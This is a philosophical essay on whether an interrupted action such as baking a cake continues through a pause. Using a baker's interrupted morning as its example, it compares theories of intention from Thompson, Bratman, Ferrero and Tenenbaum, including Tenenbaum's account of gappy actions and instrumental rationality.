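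Part of Thompson's case is grammatical, as Speaks (2009) explains in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*. "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school" gives a reason, but "I walked to the corner because I walked to school" doesn't, or not in the same way. A larger action still in progress seems to explain the smaller one. Thompson thinks that verbs like "want" and "intend" also describe something in progress. A woman may have wanted to cross the street, intended to cross it and been crossing it, even if she never reached the other side. Speaks suggests that these may describe different stages of one event. Belief is different, since "she was believing" is barely grammatical and adds nothing to "she believed".

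The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two further arguments for the view that to intend something is to be on the way to doing it. First, people intend to do things but believe that something is so, and rewording an intention to fit the pattern of belief tends to distort it. Someone who intends "that I am going home" sounds indifferent to getting there. Second, the view explains why "He is doing A because he is doing B" seems to imply "He is doing A because he intends to do B". Neither argument is decisive. If an intention is a mental state that guides what it represents, it must also be about something a person can do, because only that can be guided. A theory that treats intentions as mental states may also be able to explain the implication in the second argument.

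Thompson's theory fits the pause well. One of his examples is "He is organizing the peasants", said of a man who is taking a nap. Speaks takes such uses to show that we already think of a process as continuing even when nothing is happening to advance it. Naive explanations also work during a pause. If the baker has stopped whisking and the neighbour invites her to come and look at the burst pipe, she may refuse because she is baking a cake.

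But suppose a second organiser gave up his campaign just before lying down. The two sleeping men may look exactly alike. Thompson has to say that the first is organising the peasants and the second isn't, which is the difference we wanted to explain. Someone who thinks of intentions as mental states can add that only the first still intends to go on. Thompson could reply that intending to go on is just still being on the way to doing it, but that doesn't explain why the first man is still on the way.

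Thompson also imagines a society in which people have only naive explanations. They might first learn to say that they are turning the soil because they are going to plant tomatoes, and later adopt verbs such as "intend" for cases where the speaker doesn't expect the action to be completed. Speaks asks what this story is meant to prove. His doubt seems fair, because people could learn to talk about action before they talked about minds even if their actions had always depended on states of mind.

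Another criticism is that Thompson considers only how a part relates to a whole. Zheng argues in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action* that one part of a complex action can also explain another. The baker may be lining a tin because she is beating eggs, although neither is part of the other. This could help with interruptions, since what she did before the bell explains why she folds in the flour after it. But the same explanation works equally well for the baker who gave up and then used the eggs for the fair.

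Douglas Lavin, who also builds on Anscombe, describes an action as a self-conscious form of temporal unity. Very roughly, its phases belong together because the agent understands them as phases of what she is doing. The baker who resumes can understand the beaten eggs as the first half of her present task, while the baker for the fair only finds them useful. This is a real difference between them. But the baker who resumes may not be thinking of the eggs at 10:25, so her understanding would have to last through the pause, as her intention does.

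### Intentions as young actions

Russell develops the idea that an intention is an action at an early stage by comparing it to a tadpole. A tadpole is the same animal as the frog at an earlier stage, not a separate thing that produces it. McDowell uses a very similar image, a caterpillar, but he still calls an intention a kind of thought, whereas Russell denies that it is a mental state.

Many philosophers believe in such a state because something has to coordinate what a person does at different times. In *The Myth of a State of Intending*, Russell (2021) replies that an action can do this coordinating through its own characteristic sub-actions. Examples might be the baker glancing at the clock or telling the neighbour that she has only ten minutes. Ferrero (2017), in *Intending, acting, and doing*, likewise treats intending as a kind of doing. He thinks intending and acting look very different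 only because people compare the extremes of a continuous range. The baker at the door would be somewhere in the middle, further along than she was on Tuesday evening but less busy than at quarter past ten.

Extending Russell's comparison suggests a way to describe the baker's pause. A frog that lies still all winter is not growing, but it differs from a dead frog because of what is going on inside it. The baker, absorbed in her neighbour's story, may perform no sub-actions for several minutes. If her baking is dormant rather than dead during that time, something about her must make it so. The natural candidate is a state of mind, which Russell wants to do without.

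### Intending to act and doing nothing yet

The simplest objection to all these views is that people can intend to do something without having begun it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to blink at three tomorrow afternoon. She has no preparations to make, and until three she doesn't seem to be doing anything toward blinking.

George Wilson answers that she is doing something very slight, such as keeping track of her opportunities or biding her time. This is hard to believe when she is asleep. Thompson can say that being in progress is more abstract than visible activity, and Tenenbaum treats an intention for the future as an action with a gap at its start. But according to the encyclopedia entry, once being in progress is understood so abstractly, it is hard to say whether the blinker example refutes the theory or only shows how little progress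 there can be.

Davidson drew the opposite conclusion from such cases. If a person can intend without acting, he argued, there is no reason to deny that she has the same kind of intention when she acts. McDowell accepts that the two are of the same kind but reverses the order of explanation, starting with intention in action and then describing an intention for the future as an action in waiting. He therefore doesn't have to say that the blinker has already begun, but his account leaves open what her waiting consists in.

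Some intentions don't correspond to any single action. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone intends either to drink with dinner or to have dessert, but not both. In another, someone intends to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It would be artificial to name an action that either person is already on the way to performing.

Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. If he is no longer on the way to doing what he intends, then intending to do something is different from being on the way to doing it. If he is still on the way, he is on the way to doing something he can no longer do, and only his intention seems to explain why his steps count as directed at it. The same problem can arise during a pause. Suppose the cat knocks the baker's bowl onto the kitchen floor at 10:26, and she doesn't hear it. For the next six minutes,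 she still intends to fold flour into the eggs that were in it. Philosophers who think of intentions as mental states can say that she has an intention and a false belief, but those who think of her intention as the baking itself have to decide whether she is still baking that cake, and either answer is awkward.

### One kind of mental state

Brozzo agrees with McDowell that intentions for the future and intentions in action are not different kinds of thing, but she treats intentions as mental states. She argues against what she calls Dual Theories, which assign planning to one kind of intention and carrying out the action to another. Suppose someone intends to raise her arm in ten minutes. When she realises that the ten minutes have passed, the same intention can set her arm moving, so she needs no second one. Brozzo compares this to a person's desire to keep a three o'clock appointment.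 The desire gets him out of his chair only when the time comes, but nobody concludes that he has a separate "desire in action".

Defenders of a Dual Theory can reply that the two intentions differ in content, since the intention in action is more detailed. Brozzo answers that an intention needn't be detailed to start an action. In an example she takes from Alfred Mele, Wilma sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts to run before she has decided how to save him. Planning also continues after the action has begun. For example, a swimmer crossing the Channel who intends to do the breaststroke may tire halfway and reconsider.

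Brozzo does allow an agent many intentions at once, which she arranges in a hierarchy by a simple rule:

The intention to do A lies above the intention to do B if and only if one can do A by doing B.

The baker's intention to bake a cake would therefore lie above her intention to bake one with these eggs. Her intention to hear the neighbour out has no place in this hierarchy, because listening to the neighbour is not a way of baking a cake. Brozzo argues for counting the higher and lower intentions separately by comparing two people who intend to go to a concert by horse-drawn carriage. If there were no carriage, one would still go, while the other would rather stay at home. If the baker finds her bowl on the floor at 10:32, she may likewise drop the lower intention, keep the higher one and break some fresh eggs. She would then have kept her project of baking for tea but started a different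 cake, so whether she has resumed depends on whether we mean the project or the cake.

Brozzo can explain the pause more easily than McDowell can, because a mental state can exist without doing everything it is able to do. While the baker talks, her intention doesn't move her to do anything in the kitchen. It can still contribute to what Brozzo calls planning, for example by leading her to decide to fold in the flour as soon as the neighbour has gone, or by ruling out spending an hour next door looking at the pipe. This supports Brozzo against any theory that limits planning to the time before an action starts and execution to the time after, because the baker has already started and for twelve minutes her intention can contribute only to planning.

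## How plans hold an activity together across a pause

If the baker's intention can still contribute to planning while she listens to her neighbour, we need to know what it contributes. Bratman gives the fullest account. Philosophers of action had often started with things people do on purpose, and treated intention as a relation between an action and the desires and beliefs behind it. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which summarises a theory Bratman had set out in a book five years earlier, calls this a "glue theory". Bratman starts instead with intentions for the future, such as his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He asks why people form such intentions when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that thinking takes time, and they may have little of it when they need to act. The other is that people need to coordinate their actions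 with other people's and with their own later ones.

The baker has already started, but at 10:25 she still has to fold in the flour and bake the mixture. Her intention to do those things can play the same roles as the intention to catch a plane in Bratman's example.

### An invitation at the door

Suppose that at 10:25 a friend stops at the gate and invites the baker to a concert at seven that evening, in a town an hour away. The friend is driving there now, to spend the day in town, and has a spare seat. The baker could also take a train at six, when the baker's guests will have gone.

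The baker settled whether to bake when she formed her intention. Bratman, quoted in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), contrasts wanting to play basketball this afternoon with intending to. He has to weigh the desire against his other desires, but once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing them. The baker may want to get into the car more than she wants a cake at that moment, but she doesn't have to compare the two desires.

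She could still reopen the question, since intentions can be revoked. Bratman says that people normally don't reconsider an intention unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and that they often keep to it even then. His example is a man on his way to the theatre who learns that he could hear a string quartet instead. The news gives him some reason to reconsider but doesn't oblige him to. The friend's invitation is news of this kind. If the baker learned that her oven had broken, she would have to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do. People also differ in how readily they reconsider. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) quotes a passage from the 1987 book in which one planner reconsiders whenever things differ slightly from what he expected and another would need an earthquake to do so.

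People who intend to do something must also work out how to do it, because plans are usually partial. Someone who intends to fly on Sunday must at some point decide how to get to the airport. During her pause, the baker may wonder whether she will have to beat the eggs again, since they have been standing for five minutes. If she remembers that she has no jam for the filling and asks her neighbour for a jar, she is arguably working on the cake again, so there is no sharp line between planning during a pause and ending the pause.

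Finally, the intention rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman can't take the afternoon limousine to the airport because he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't consider its price. Similarly, the baker's plan excludes the car but not the train. She can consider the train on its merits, asking whether she would enjoy the concert and what the ticket costs.

When the neighbour leaves and the baker sees that it is time to go back, her intention will normally lead her back to the kitchen. This can happen even if she has changed part of the plan on the doorstep, perhaps by deciding on cream instead of jam. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes a similar case, in which a law student switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps the plan of earning a degree.

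### A test for a surviving intention

These roles suggest a test. The baker's intention has survived the pause if, throughout it, she

1. rules out options that conflict with finishing the cake,
2. looks for any means she still needs,
3. watches for the moment to return, and
4. returns at that moment without deciding afresh whether to finish.

The table applies the test to the five ways the morning can go, with the friend's invitation added to each.

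| Outcome | Rules out the car | Looks for means | Watches for the moment to return | Returns without deciding afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pauses and resumes | Yes | Yes, if she needs any | Yes | Yes |
| She completes the cake without a pause | Yes | Yes, if she needs any | There is no pause | There is no return |
| She abandons it | No | No | No | She does not return |
| She forgets it | Unclear | No | No | Unclear, if she starts on the eggs at noon |
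| She starts a second cake | Not after dropping the first plan and before adopting the second | As for the car | As for the car | No |

The test separates the baker who resumes from the one who gives up and then uses the same eggs for the school fair. If the friend had asked during the few minutes when the second baker had no plan to bake, nothing about the cake would have stopped her from getting into the car. The test also avoids the circularity in McDowell's account, where the sameness of the intention and the sameness of the action each seemed to depend on the other. We don't need to decide whether the baker's morning contained one baking or two in order to ask whether she would have gotten into the car.

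But the conditions can't require constant thought, so they have to concern what the baker would do if the occasion arose. The forgetful baker is therefore still hard to classify, because the friend's invitation might itself remind her of the eggs. Makowski notes that Bratman deliberately sets aside intentions that people give up without reconsidering them, so Bratman's theory offers little help with lapses. Research on people's memory for their intentions is more directly relevant.

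The fourth condition can also give the wrong result. Suppose the invitation does make the baker reconsider. She weighs the concert against the cake for a minute, chooses the cake, and goes back to the kitchen at 10:32. She fails the condition because she made a new decision, but it seems wrong to say that she gave up the cake. We could say that she kept her intention while she reconsidered it, although intentions are supposed to settle what to do, and hers did not for that minute.

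The opposite error is also possible. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine someone who decides to take up Tai Chi and is immediately knocked unconscious by a baseball. When she wakes, the intention is gone. Later she remembers making the decision, but not why she made it, and signs up for classes only because of that memory. They compare this to following an expert's advice. A forgetful baker who found her own note saying "Finish the cake" might likewise follow it without asking whether a cake was still a good idea. She would seem to meet the fourth condition, but she would be acting on a new intention.

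Even when the test gives a clear answer, it doesn't show that the baker is baking at 10:25. Her intention on Tuesday evening to bake the next morning could already have led her to refuse an invitation for Wednesday morning, buy eggs, watch for ten o'clock and begin without deciding again. That intention plays the same roles as her intention during the pause. These roles explain why she hasn't given up the cake, but something else, such as the work she has already done, must explain why she is in the middle of baking it.

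### The costs of thinking again

Bratman argues that it is usually rational for intentions to resist reconsideration. Thinking again takes time, and a person's other plans may depend on the one she reopens. The baker would have to consider what to tell her guests, whether the eggs would keep and what else to serve. Let B be how much better off she would be if she switched to the better alternative, and C the cost of reconsidering. Bratman's distinction then comes to this:

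reconsidering is worth it if and only if B > C.

If B is positive but smaller than C, it can be reasonable for her to stay with the cake, even though she would reasonably have gone to the concert if she had stopped to think.

She can't usually work out B without doing much of the thinking she was trying to avoid, so people rely on habits of reconsideration. Bratman considers such a habit reasonable if it can be expected to satisfy the person's rational desires well enough in the long run. Coordination matters here too, as well as the effort of thinking. A friend will go out of her way to meet someone for lunch if she knows that he keeps his appointments, and a writer can justify the sacrifices of starting a book only if she expects to stay with it. Acting on an intention also changes the world so that continuing makes more sense. Once the baker has beaten the eggs, for example, a cake is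 only half an hour away. Makowski, summarising Bratman, calls this the snowball effect.

But a habit that is good in general can lead to the wrong choice in a particular case. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of worshipping rules because they would keep a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. To avoid a similar charge, Bratman says that if someone finds it obvious that reconsidering is worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she must reconsider.

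Bratman applies this limit to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and drinking can't change that. Edward McClennen argues that she should be resolute and drink, since a policy of sticking to her plans would win her the money. Bratman replies that by then it is obvious that she has no good reason to drink, so the policy no longer protects her intention.

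### Why stick to it now?

Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report", a judgement of what is best given what one knows so far. If an intention is only that, the baker should keep hers only while her reasons for baking hold up. Hinchman (2017) raises the underlying objection by asking why the perspective of the person who has to act shouldn't decide what is rational for her to do. (His own answer is that someone who forms an intention expects to be swept along later by a story she tells about herself.) The time and effort of reconsidering only partly answer the objection, because they don't help once the baker has reconsidered and found the cake and the concert equally worthwhile.

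Bratman later replied by appealing to self-governance over time. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who can't rank the two. The man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Bratman accepts that the man governs himself at each moment, because each decision accords with something he values. But Bratman argues that switching breaks the connections between the man's earlier and later plans, so he governs himself less well over time.

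Bratman explains why these connections matter by comparing them to the connections between people who act together. When two people share an intention, each intends that they succeed partly through the other's intention, and that their detailed plans fit together. He thinks one person's earlier and later intentions are related in much the same way, except that the later ones can't influence the earlier ones. The intentions of people who build a cathedral over several generations are related similarly.

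This comparison still doesn't explain why anyone should care about being connected to her past in this way. Bratman considers whether people simply value steadfastness, but thinks this would be a concern for mental tidiness. He proposes that a self-governing planner has governing her own life over time as one of her ends. If she resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party and wants several when she gets there, this end can give her enough reason to keep to one, though her other ends may outweigh it.

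So for Bratman, a past decision matters now because of something the agent cares about now, not merely because she made it. This answers Hinchman's question, but it gives a reason to stick to a decision only to someone who has the end Bratman describes. It also doesn't settle whether her intention has survived. A baker who should have gone to the concert but stubbornly refuses to reconsider has kept her intention just as much as a baker with good reason to stay.

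### Trails of crumbs and houses

Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, argues that intentions for the future are worth having because they make a certain kind of activity possible, whether or not they also help people get more of what they want. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, contrasts following a trail of breadcrumbs, or piling up stones, with building a house. Someone following a trail only needs to look for the next crumb, but a builder has to choose each step with the whole house in mind, because the foundations must support a roof that doesn't exist yet.

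Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, calls activities like following the trail merely continuous. Ferrero's example is a pigeon pecking seeds, which only goes after the seeds near it, although an observer can describe it as foraging for an hour. A merely continuous activity can even have a destination. A driver may compare two highways to the same city, choose one, and from then on just stay in lane and follow the traffic.

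Building a house is what Ferrero calls a unified activity. Its steps have to fit together from start to finish, and the agent must keep appreciating that structure and finding the activity worth doing. A whole arch may collapse if the builder stops before placing the keystone, whereas a heap of stones is just smaller if someone stops adding to it.

This distinction helps explain what people need to remember to resume an activity after a pause. Someone who stops to rest on the trail can continue from the crumb at his feet without remembering how far he has come, but the baker has to remember how far he has got and what the mixture is for. Ferrero also separates an activity's unity from its having an end point, so he can explain how people resume some activities that have no natural finish. For example, two friends can take up a conversation where they left it because what they say next has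 to fit what they said before.

But Ferrero's description of unified activity needs adjusting for pauses. He says that the agent appreciates the overall structure at every moment, but the baker may think only about the pipe for five minutes. Her appreciation would have to be a standing state that continues while her attention is elsewhere. His claim about intentions also fits some bakers better than others. A novice who ticks off each line of a recipe could make a cake by responding only to the next instruction, much as the driver follows the road. Ferrero could reply that the unity then comes from the person who wrote the recipe, as he says of a speaker who reads out a paper written earlier. If so, an agent can complete and even resume a structured activity without having the whole structure in mind, as long as someone has worked it out beforehand.

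### Acting on one's own decision

Several philosophers see a deeper problem in acting on an earlier decision. In Nefsky and Tenenbaum's example, someone decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito at Taco Hut, and at noon she gets up and goes. If she simply carries out the morning's decision, her earlier self seems to be controlling her, but if she decides again at noon, the decision at breakfast did not settle what she would do.

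David Velleman concludes that decisions must give people new reasons to follow through. Sarah Paul suggests that one such reason is that following through preserves people's ability to treat their own decisions as authoritative. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that a woman who chose a burrito because it would be delicious would then be eating it partly to protect her capacity to make decisions. They add that giving someone a new reason to act can be a form of coercion, as when a robber gives his victim a reason to hand over her wallet.

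Bratman has proposed a requirement of rationality instead of a new reason. Roughly, if a person formed an intention to do X at a later time, and has confidently regarded her grounds as adequate ever since, she ought to do X when that time comes. She can satisfy this requirement by doing X or by changing her view of her grounds. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that people can also use rational requirements to manipulate one another. For example, if someone has resolved to clean her house thoroughly, and I scatter my dirty laundry around it and stop her from removing it, she must wash my clothes or give up her plan.

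Ferrero proposes that the earlier decision gives the agent a reason not to deliberate again, provided that she is no better placed to deliberate now and would probably reach the same conclusion. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this makes following one's own decision too much like taking expert advice. The proposal also doesn't fit the burrito example, since the woman may know much better at noon what she feels like eating.

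They think there was no problem to solve. The woman who goes to Taco Hut is the woman who decided to go, so she is acting on her own intention, just as she would be if she had decided a second earlier. The case looks like manipulation only if we treat her earlier self as a different agent. But a different agent could only persuade or force her to go, and couldn't form an intention for her to carry out.

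Nefsky and Tenenbaum also reject Bratman's verdict on shuffling. A customer who finds a red shirt and a blue one equally good may change his mind three times at the counter. He is indecisive, but he has kept the same point of view throughout, that either shirt will do. They think the same is true if he goes to lunch between two of the changes. This seems right about autonomy, though a baker who changed her mind as often between the cake and the car might end up with neither. Bratman's earlier points about cost and coordination are enough to explain what would be wrong with that.

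If they are right, the baker doesn't need a special reason at 10:32 to defer to her earlier self, who started the cake at ten. She can act on the intention she still has. But being the same person isn't enough to show that she still has it, because the baker who forgot her cake is also the person who started it.

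## Actions with gaps in them

Bratman thinks the baker standing at the door refuses a lift to the concert because she still intends to bake a cake. Tenenbaum thinks it is enough to say that she refuses because she is baking one. His book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) gives a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue their ends, whatever those ends are. His theory begins and ends with actions, whereas most others begin with states of mind, such as preferences or intentions, and end with a choice or a decision. For example, the baker is making the batter because she is making a cake.

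The theory's one basic rule is that someone pursuing an end should take means sufficient for it. It follows that she shouldn't pursue ends she can't achieve together, since she can't take sufficient means to all of them. Tenenbaum claims that these rules cover everything legitimate in the special requirements that other philosophers place on intentions. To defend this claim, he has to explain how someone can be pursuing an end while doing nothing toward it.

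### What fills a gap

Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, quotes the book's definition of a gappy action. Slightly simplified, it is this:

An action that lasts from t0 to tn is gappy if, for stretches between t0 and tn, the agent does nothing that is a means to the action.

A means can be a part of the action, such as folding in the flour, or a step that helps it along, such as turning on the oven. In Tenenbaum's example, he turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking on the cat and listening to the radio fall in the gaps. The parts of the action can also have gaps, since he may check on the cat again halfway through whipping the eggs. According to Haase, Tenenbaum thinks this division must end in basic actions that have no gaps.

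Tenenbaum doesn't listen to the radio for the sake of the cake, but the cake still limits his listening. If a friend rings to ask for help with moving house, he will say that he can't, because he is baking. Nor can he listen for as long as he likes, because the eggs will collapse. The baker's talk with her neighbour fits this description, because as long as she is baking a cake, the talk has to leave her enough time to finish. (All this relies on the broad reading of "is baking", on which the project is under way.)

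### One more minute of radio

It is hard to say exactly how much time is enough. In the version of the example on The Brains Blog, the mixer drowns out the radio, so Tenenbaum can't listen and work at the same time. We can give the baker the same difficulty and add some figures.

On another Wednesday, nobody rings the bell. At 10:20 she has whipped her eggs, and she turns on the radio. The cake must be out of the oven by noon, when she has to leave the house. Folding in the flour and filling the tin will take her eight minutes and the baking twenty-five, so she needs thirty-three minutes. Whipped eggs keep for about half an hour, but they lose air from the start. If she adds the flour at once, the sponge will be 60 millimetres high, and every minute of waiting takes half a millimetre off. After n minutes of radio, then,

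height = 60 − n/2 millimetres.

| Minutes of radio | Flour goes in | Cake comes out | Height | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:20 | 10:53 | 60 mm | Yes |
| 10 | 10:30 | 11:03 | 55 mm | Yes |
| 30 | 10:50 | 11:23 | 45 mm | Probably |
| 45 | 11:05 | 11:38 | 37.5 mm | Hard to say |
| 60 | 11:20 | 11:53 | 30 mm | No |

At each point, she would rather hear another minute of the programme than save half a millimetre, which nobody at the table could see or taste. No single minute ruins the cake, but sixty of them leave her with a flat sponge, and she would gladly have missed the whole programme to avoid that.

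The last minute she can stop listening and still finish by noon is 11:27. The eggs become unusable well before then, but her end doesn't determine the last minute she can safely use them, because she never decided how high a sponge has to be. Tenenbaum calls such an end indeterminate and thinks almost all the ends people pursue are like this.

According to decision theory, a rational agent chooses whatever has the greatest expected value for her. Someone who accepts this will reply that there must be a best minute to stop, and that we could calculate it if we knew how much the baker valued each millimetre and each minute of radio. Tenenbaum denies that she must value them at any definite rate. A theory of instrumental rationality is not supposed to restrict what people care about. He argues that if it must allow someone to prefer the destruction of a university to scratching his finger, it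 can hardly rule out wanting a cake that is merely good enough.

### Rational at each minute but not over the hour

If the baker had to do what she most preferred at every minute, she would listen until she had ruined the eggs. If she had to stop at one particular minute, the requirement would be arbitrary, since stopping a minute later would do as well. Tenenbaum concludes that she may stop at any of many minutes, although at each she would prefer to go on listening, and that she must stop at one of them before it is clearly too late. At 10:35, for example, she is permitted to act against her preference but not required to.

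So someone can be rational at each moment of an interval and still be irrational over the whole of it. The baker who listens until 11:20 may have made no mistake at any minute, because at each one she was free to wait until the next, but she still pursued her cake irrationally over the hour.

Replying to critics in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) also accepts that a writer who puts off a book for a long time, then picks up speed and finishes a good one before it is too late, has pursued the book rationally throughout, even while he was putting it off. He may have wasted time that he wanted for other things, but that is a failure in his other pursuits. By the same reasoning, nobody can tell at 10:40 whether the baker's break is part of an irrational hour, because it depends on what she does next.

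Andreou, one of the five critics, suggests that a person might be irrational at a moment because of what she is in the middle of doing, such as frittering away her life. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is unlike crossing a street. A woman hit by a bus halfway across was still crossing the street, but someone who reforms after years of television was not frittering away her life, because in the end she didn't fritter it away. This reply is less convincing on a smaller scale. If the baker's son tells her at 10:50 that she is letting the eggs go flat, he is right even if she gets up at once. Tenenbaum adds that he could concede Andreou's point without much damage to his view, because the fault would still depend on more than her state at 10:50.

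Tenenbaum argues that there is no hidden last minute by using the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A scientist fits a woman with a device that gives her permanent electric shocks, and pays her $100,000 each time she turns it up a setting. She can hardly feel the difference between one setting and the next, and she can never go back. Each step seems worth taking, but at the top she would be in agony and would return all the money to be free of it. Decision theory implies that there is a last setting at which she may stop.

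Tenenbaum asks us to imagine someone who already has back pain as bad as setting 400 and is offered $100,000, once only, to test a cosmetic that would make the pain as bad as setting 401. It seems absurd to call her irrational for accepting. But the self-torturer takes the same step for the same money in going from 400 to 401, so the fault in the long series can't lie in that step. Tenenbaum's explanation is that the whole series threatens the self-torturer's end of living without much pain, while the single offer does not.

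The baker's case works in the same way. If her son had whipped the eggs half an hour before she came home, she could reasonably listen to a one-minute weather forecast before adding the flour, and it would make no difference if he had whipped them a minute earlier or later. Tenenbaum says the puzzle doesn't depend on vague thresholds, because repeated gambles can produce a very similar one. If each minute of radio brought a one-in-a-hundred chance that the cat would knock over the bowl, the baker might sensibly listen for one more minute, but over an hour her chance of losing the eggs would be about 45 per cent.

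### When the gap comes first

The definition of a gappy action allows the gap to come at the beginning. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a person who sees that his fence needs painting can start early by painting the first yard, foot or inch, or just by forming the intention to paint it soon, which Tenenbaum treats as the limiting case of starting early. In *Rational powers and inaction*, Paul (2023) illustrates the idea with someone who intends in winter to get in shape next summer. On Tenenbaum's view, she is already pursuing that end, although all the active parts are still to come.

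The baker's intention on Tuesday evening would then be an action that has already begun, starting with a gap that lasts until ten the next morning. It sounds wrong to say that she is baking that evening, but for a theory of rationality Tenenbaum needs only the claim that a single process is already under way. He points out that most people would hesitate to say that a man is making an omelette when he opens the fridge to see which ingredients are missing, but few would deny that he is pursuing the end of making one.

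If this is right, the theory needs no separate state of intention. On Tuesday the baker has to buy eggs and refuse invitations for Wednesday morning because she is pursuing an end and must take sufficient means to it. She has to turn down the friend with the car at 10:25 for the same reason. Tenenbaum credits Bratman with showing that desires and preferences can't account for action over time, but he doesn't think the remedy is to add another state of mind.

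Haase sees a problem with the word "action". The book defines a gappy action as a particular thing that extends through an interval, so a gap in the middle has part of the action on either side. It is less clear what identifies an action that has so far consisted only of a gap. Helen Steward, whose account of processes Tenenbaum finds congenial, identifies a process by the place and time of its initial segment. If that segment is the forming of an intention, Haase argues, the action starts in the agent's mind, or at any rate inside her body, but Tenenbaum introduced actions as events or processes in the external world. The idea of a gap therefore seems to suit the baker's pause at 10:25 on Wednesday, when there are at least beaten eggs in a bowl, better than her intention the night before.

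### The swimmer who never registers

Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, argues that someone can be irrational about what he intends before he has begun to do it. A man decides to swim in a race tomorrow. He knows that he has to register online and that registration is about to close. Other people have reminded him, and he has had plenty of time to think, but he still doesn't intend to register. He breaks a rule that many philosophers accept:

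Rationality requires that, if someone intends to X and believes that he will X only if he intends to Y, he intends to Y.

The man has not packed his swimming things or looked up the way to the pool. If he never does anything towards the race, Brunero thinks, there is no action under way for Tenenbaum's rules to apply to. Tenenbaum could say that the man is in an initial gap, but a gap needs something around it, and Brunero compares this gap to the hole in a doughnut after somebody has eaten it. He suggests that Tenenbaum should let intentions for the future, as well as actions, set the standard for what is rational.

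Tenenbaum answers that most swimmers will have done something. If the man has turned down a party or moved a meeting because of the race, he has already done something toward swimming in it. Tenenbaum admits that a man who had done nothing at all would still seem incoherent, but suggests that the fault may lie in his beliefs. If intending to swim involves believing that he will, then he believes both that he will swim and that he won't unless he registers, yet he has no intention of registering. Without the belief in success, there may be no incoherence. A climber can intend to reach the top of Everest without believing that he will. He can also believe that he needs very expensive equipment to get there, but buy the cheap kind in the hope that he is wrong. Tenenbaum also mentions the option of saying that the process of swimming in the race had started, but something interrupted it before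 any bodily part of it began.

Accepting this last option means accepting most of Brunero's view. If nothing bodily had happened, the process was presumably in the man's mind, and something in his mind that makes it irrational for him not to register is very like an intention.

The answer about the party also has an awkward result. If turning down a party is a means to swimming in the race, then turning down the friend who is moving house is a means to baking the cake, and Tenenbaum is briefly working on his cake while he is on the phone. He can accept that, since a gap may have small active parts. But suppose nobody rings or offers the baker a lift. She might then go twelve minutes without the cake affecting anything she does, yet it still limits what she may do, and nothing she does during those minutes can explain why.

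### What brings the baker back

On Tenenbaum's theory, the baker can change her mind, put things off and take breaks, provided that she doesn't do so too much. Paul asks how people stay within that limit. Tenenbaum likes to quote a Leonard Cohen song about a lover who is faithful "give or take a night or two", and Paul replies that people often lapse far more than that. Tenenbaum attributes success to qualities such as resoluteness and self-control. To Paul, these sound like names for patterns of behaviour, and she wants to know what mechanism produces the patterns. One possible mechanism is that people try to follow a principle, such as never reopening a decision without good reason. The principle may be stricter than rationality requires but still worth accepting for its results. For example, a baker who never touches the radio until the cake is in the oven will miss some harmless music,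 but she will finish the cake.

Tenenbaum comes closest to an answer in his reply to another critic, who imagines taking *War and Peace* to the beach and preferring, at every moment, not to read it. Tenenbaum says that "Do it enough times" is all the guidance instrumental rationality can give such a reader. He compares this reader to a first-time skydiver at the open door of the plane. The guide gives the skydiver a little time to collect himself, but not too much, and no theory could specify the moment when he must jump.

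People who know that they tend to overrun can adopt what Tenenbaum calls intermediate policies, such as reading ten pages before breakfast. If someone expects to fail without such a policy, adopting one is part of taking sufficient means, so Tenenbaum's basic rule requires it. A baker who often loses an hour to the radio should therefore decide at 10:20 to switch it off at 10:30. This is close to Paul's position, but Tenenbaum gives more weight to the drawbacks of strictness. He describes people who can't enjoy a sunny day in March because their work schedule allows no exceptions.

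Something still has to make the baker notice that it is half past ten and get up, even though she is absorbed in the programme. Tenenbaum himself points out that a writer with a strict policy of working from nine to seven can waste the day in small gaps. His theory describes what the baker has to do, which is return in time. Paul asks what makes her return, and that question is at least partly one for psychologists.

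Paul has a separate objection about intentions with "if" or "or" in them. Suppose she intends to walk to the library if Ivy is there, or to walk either to the library or to the store. These intentions constrain her like any others, since it would be irrational for her to do something that made the walk impossible. But she is still on her couch because she doesn't yet know where Ivy is, and it would be implausible to say that she is now walking to the library.

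Tenenbaum's reply to Paul deals with other parts of her criticism, but he could draw an answer from his account of planning a trip to Rio de Janeiro during the pandemic. Once he realised that he didn't know whether he could fly there and back, he could no longer be travelling to Rio, but he could be leaving open the possibility of going. Paul on her couch could likewise be keeping a walk to the library possible. But unless something threatens the walk, she has nothing to do to keep it possible, so this action too would consist entirely of a gap. Such intentions cause less trouble inside an action that has already started. The baker at the door may intend to beat the eggs again if they have fallen and otherwise to add the flour, and either step would be part of the baking she has begun.

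### A long gap or an abandoned cake

The length of a gap doesn't determine whether someone has given up, since a baker can abandon her cake after thirty seconds answering the door. Going back to work doesn't settle it either, because she may be reusing the eggs to make something else for the school fair.

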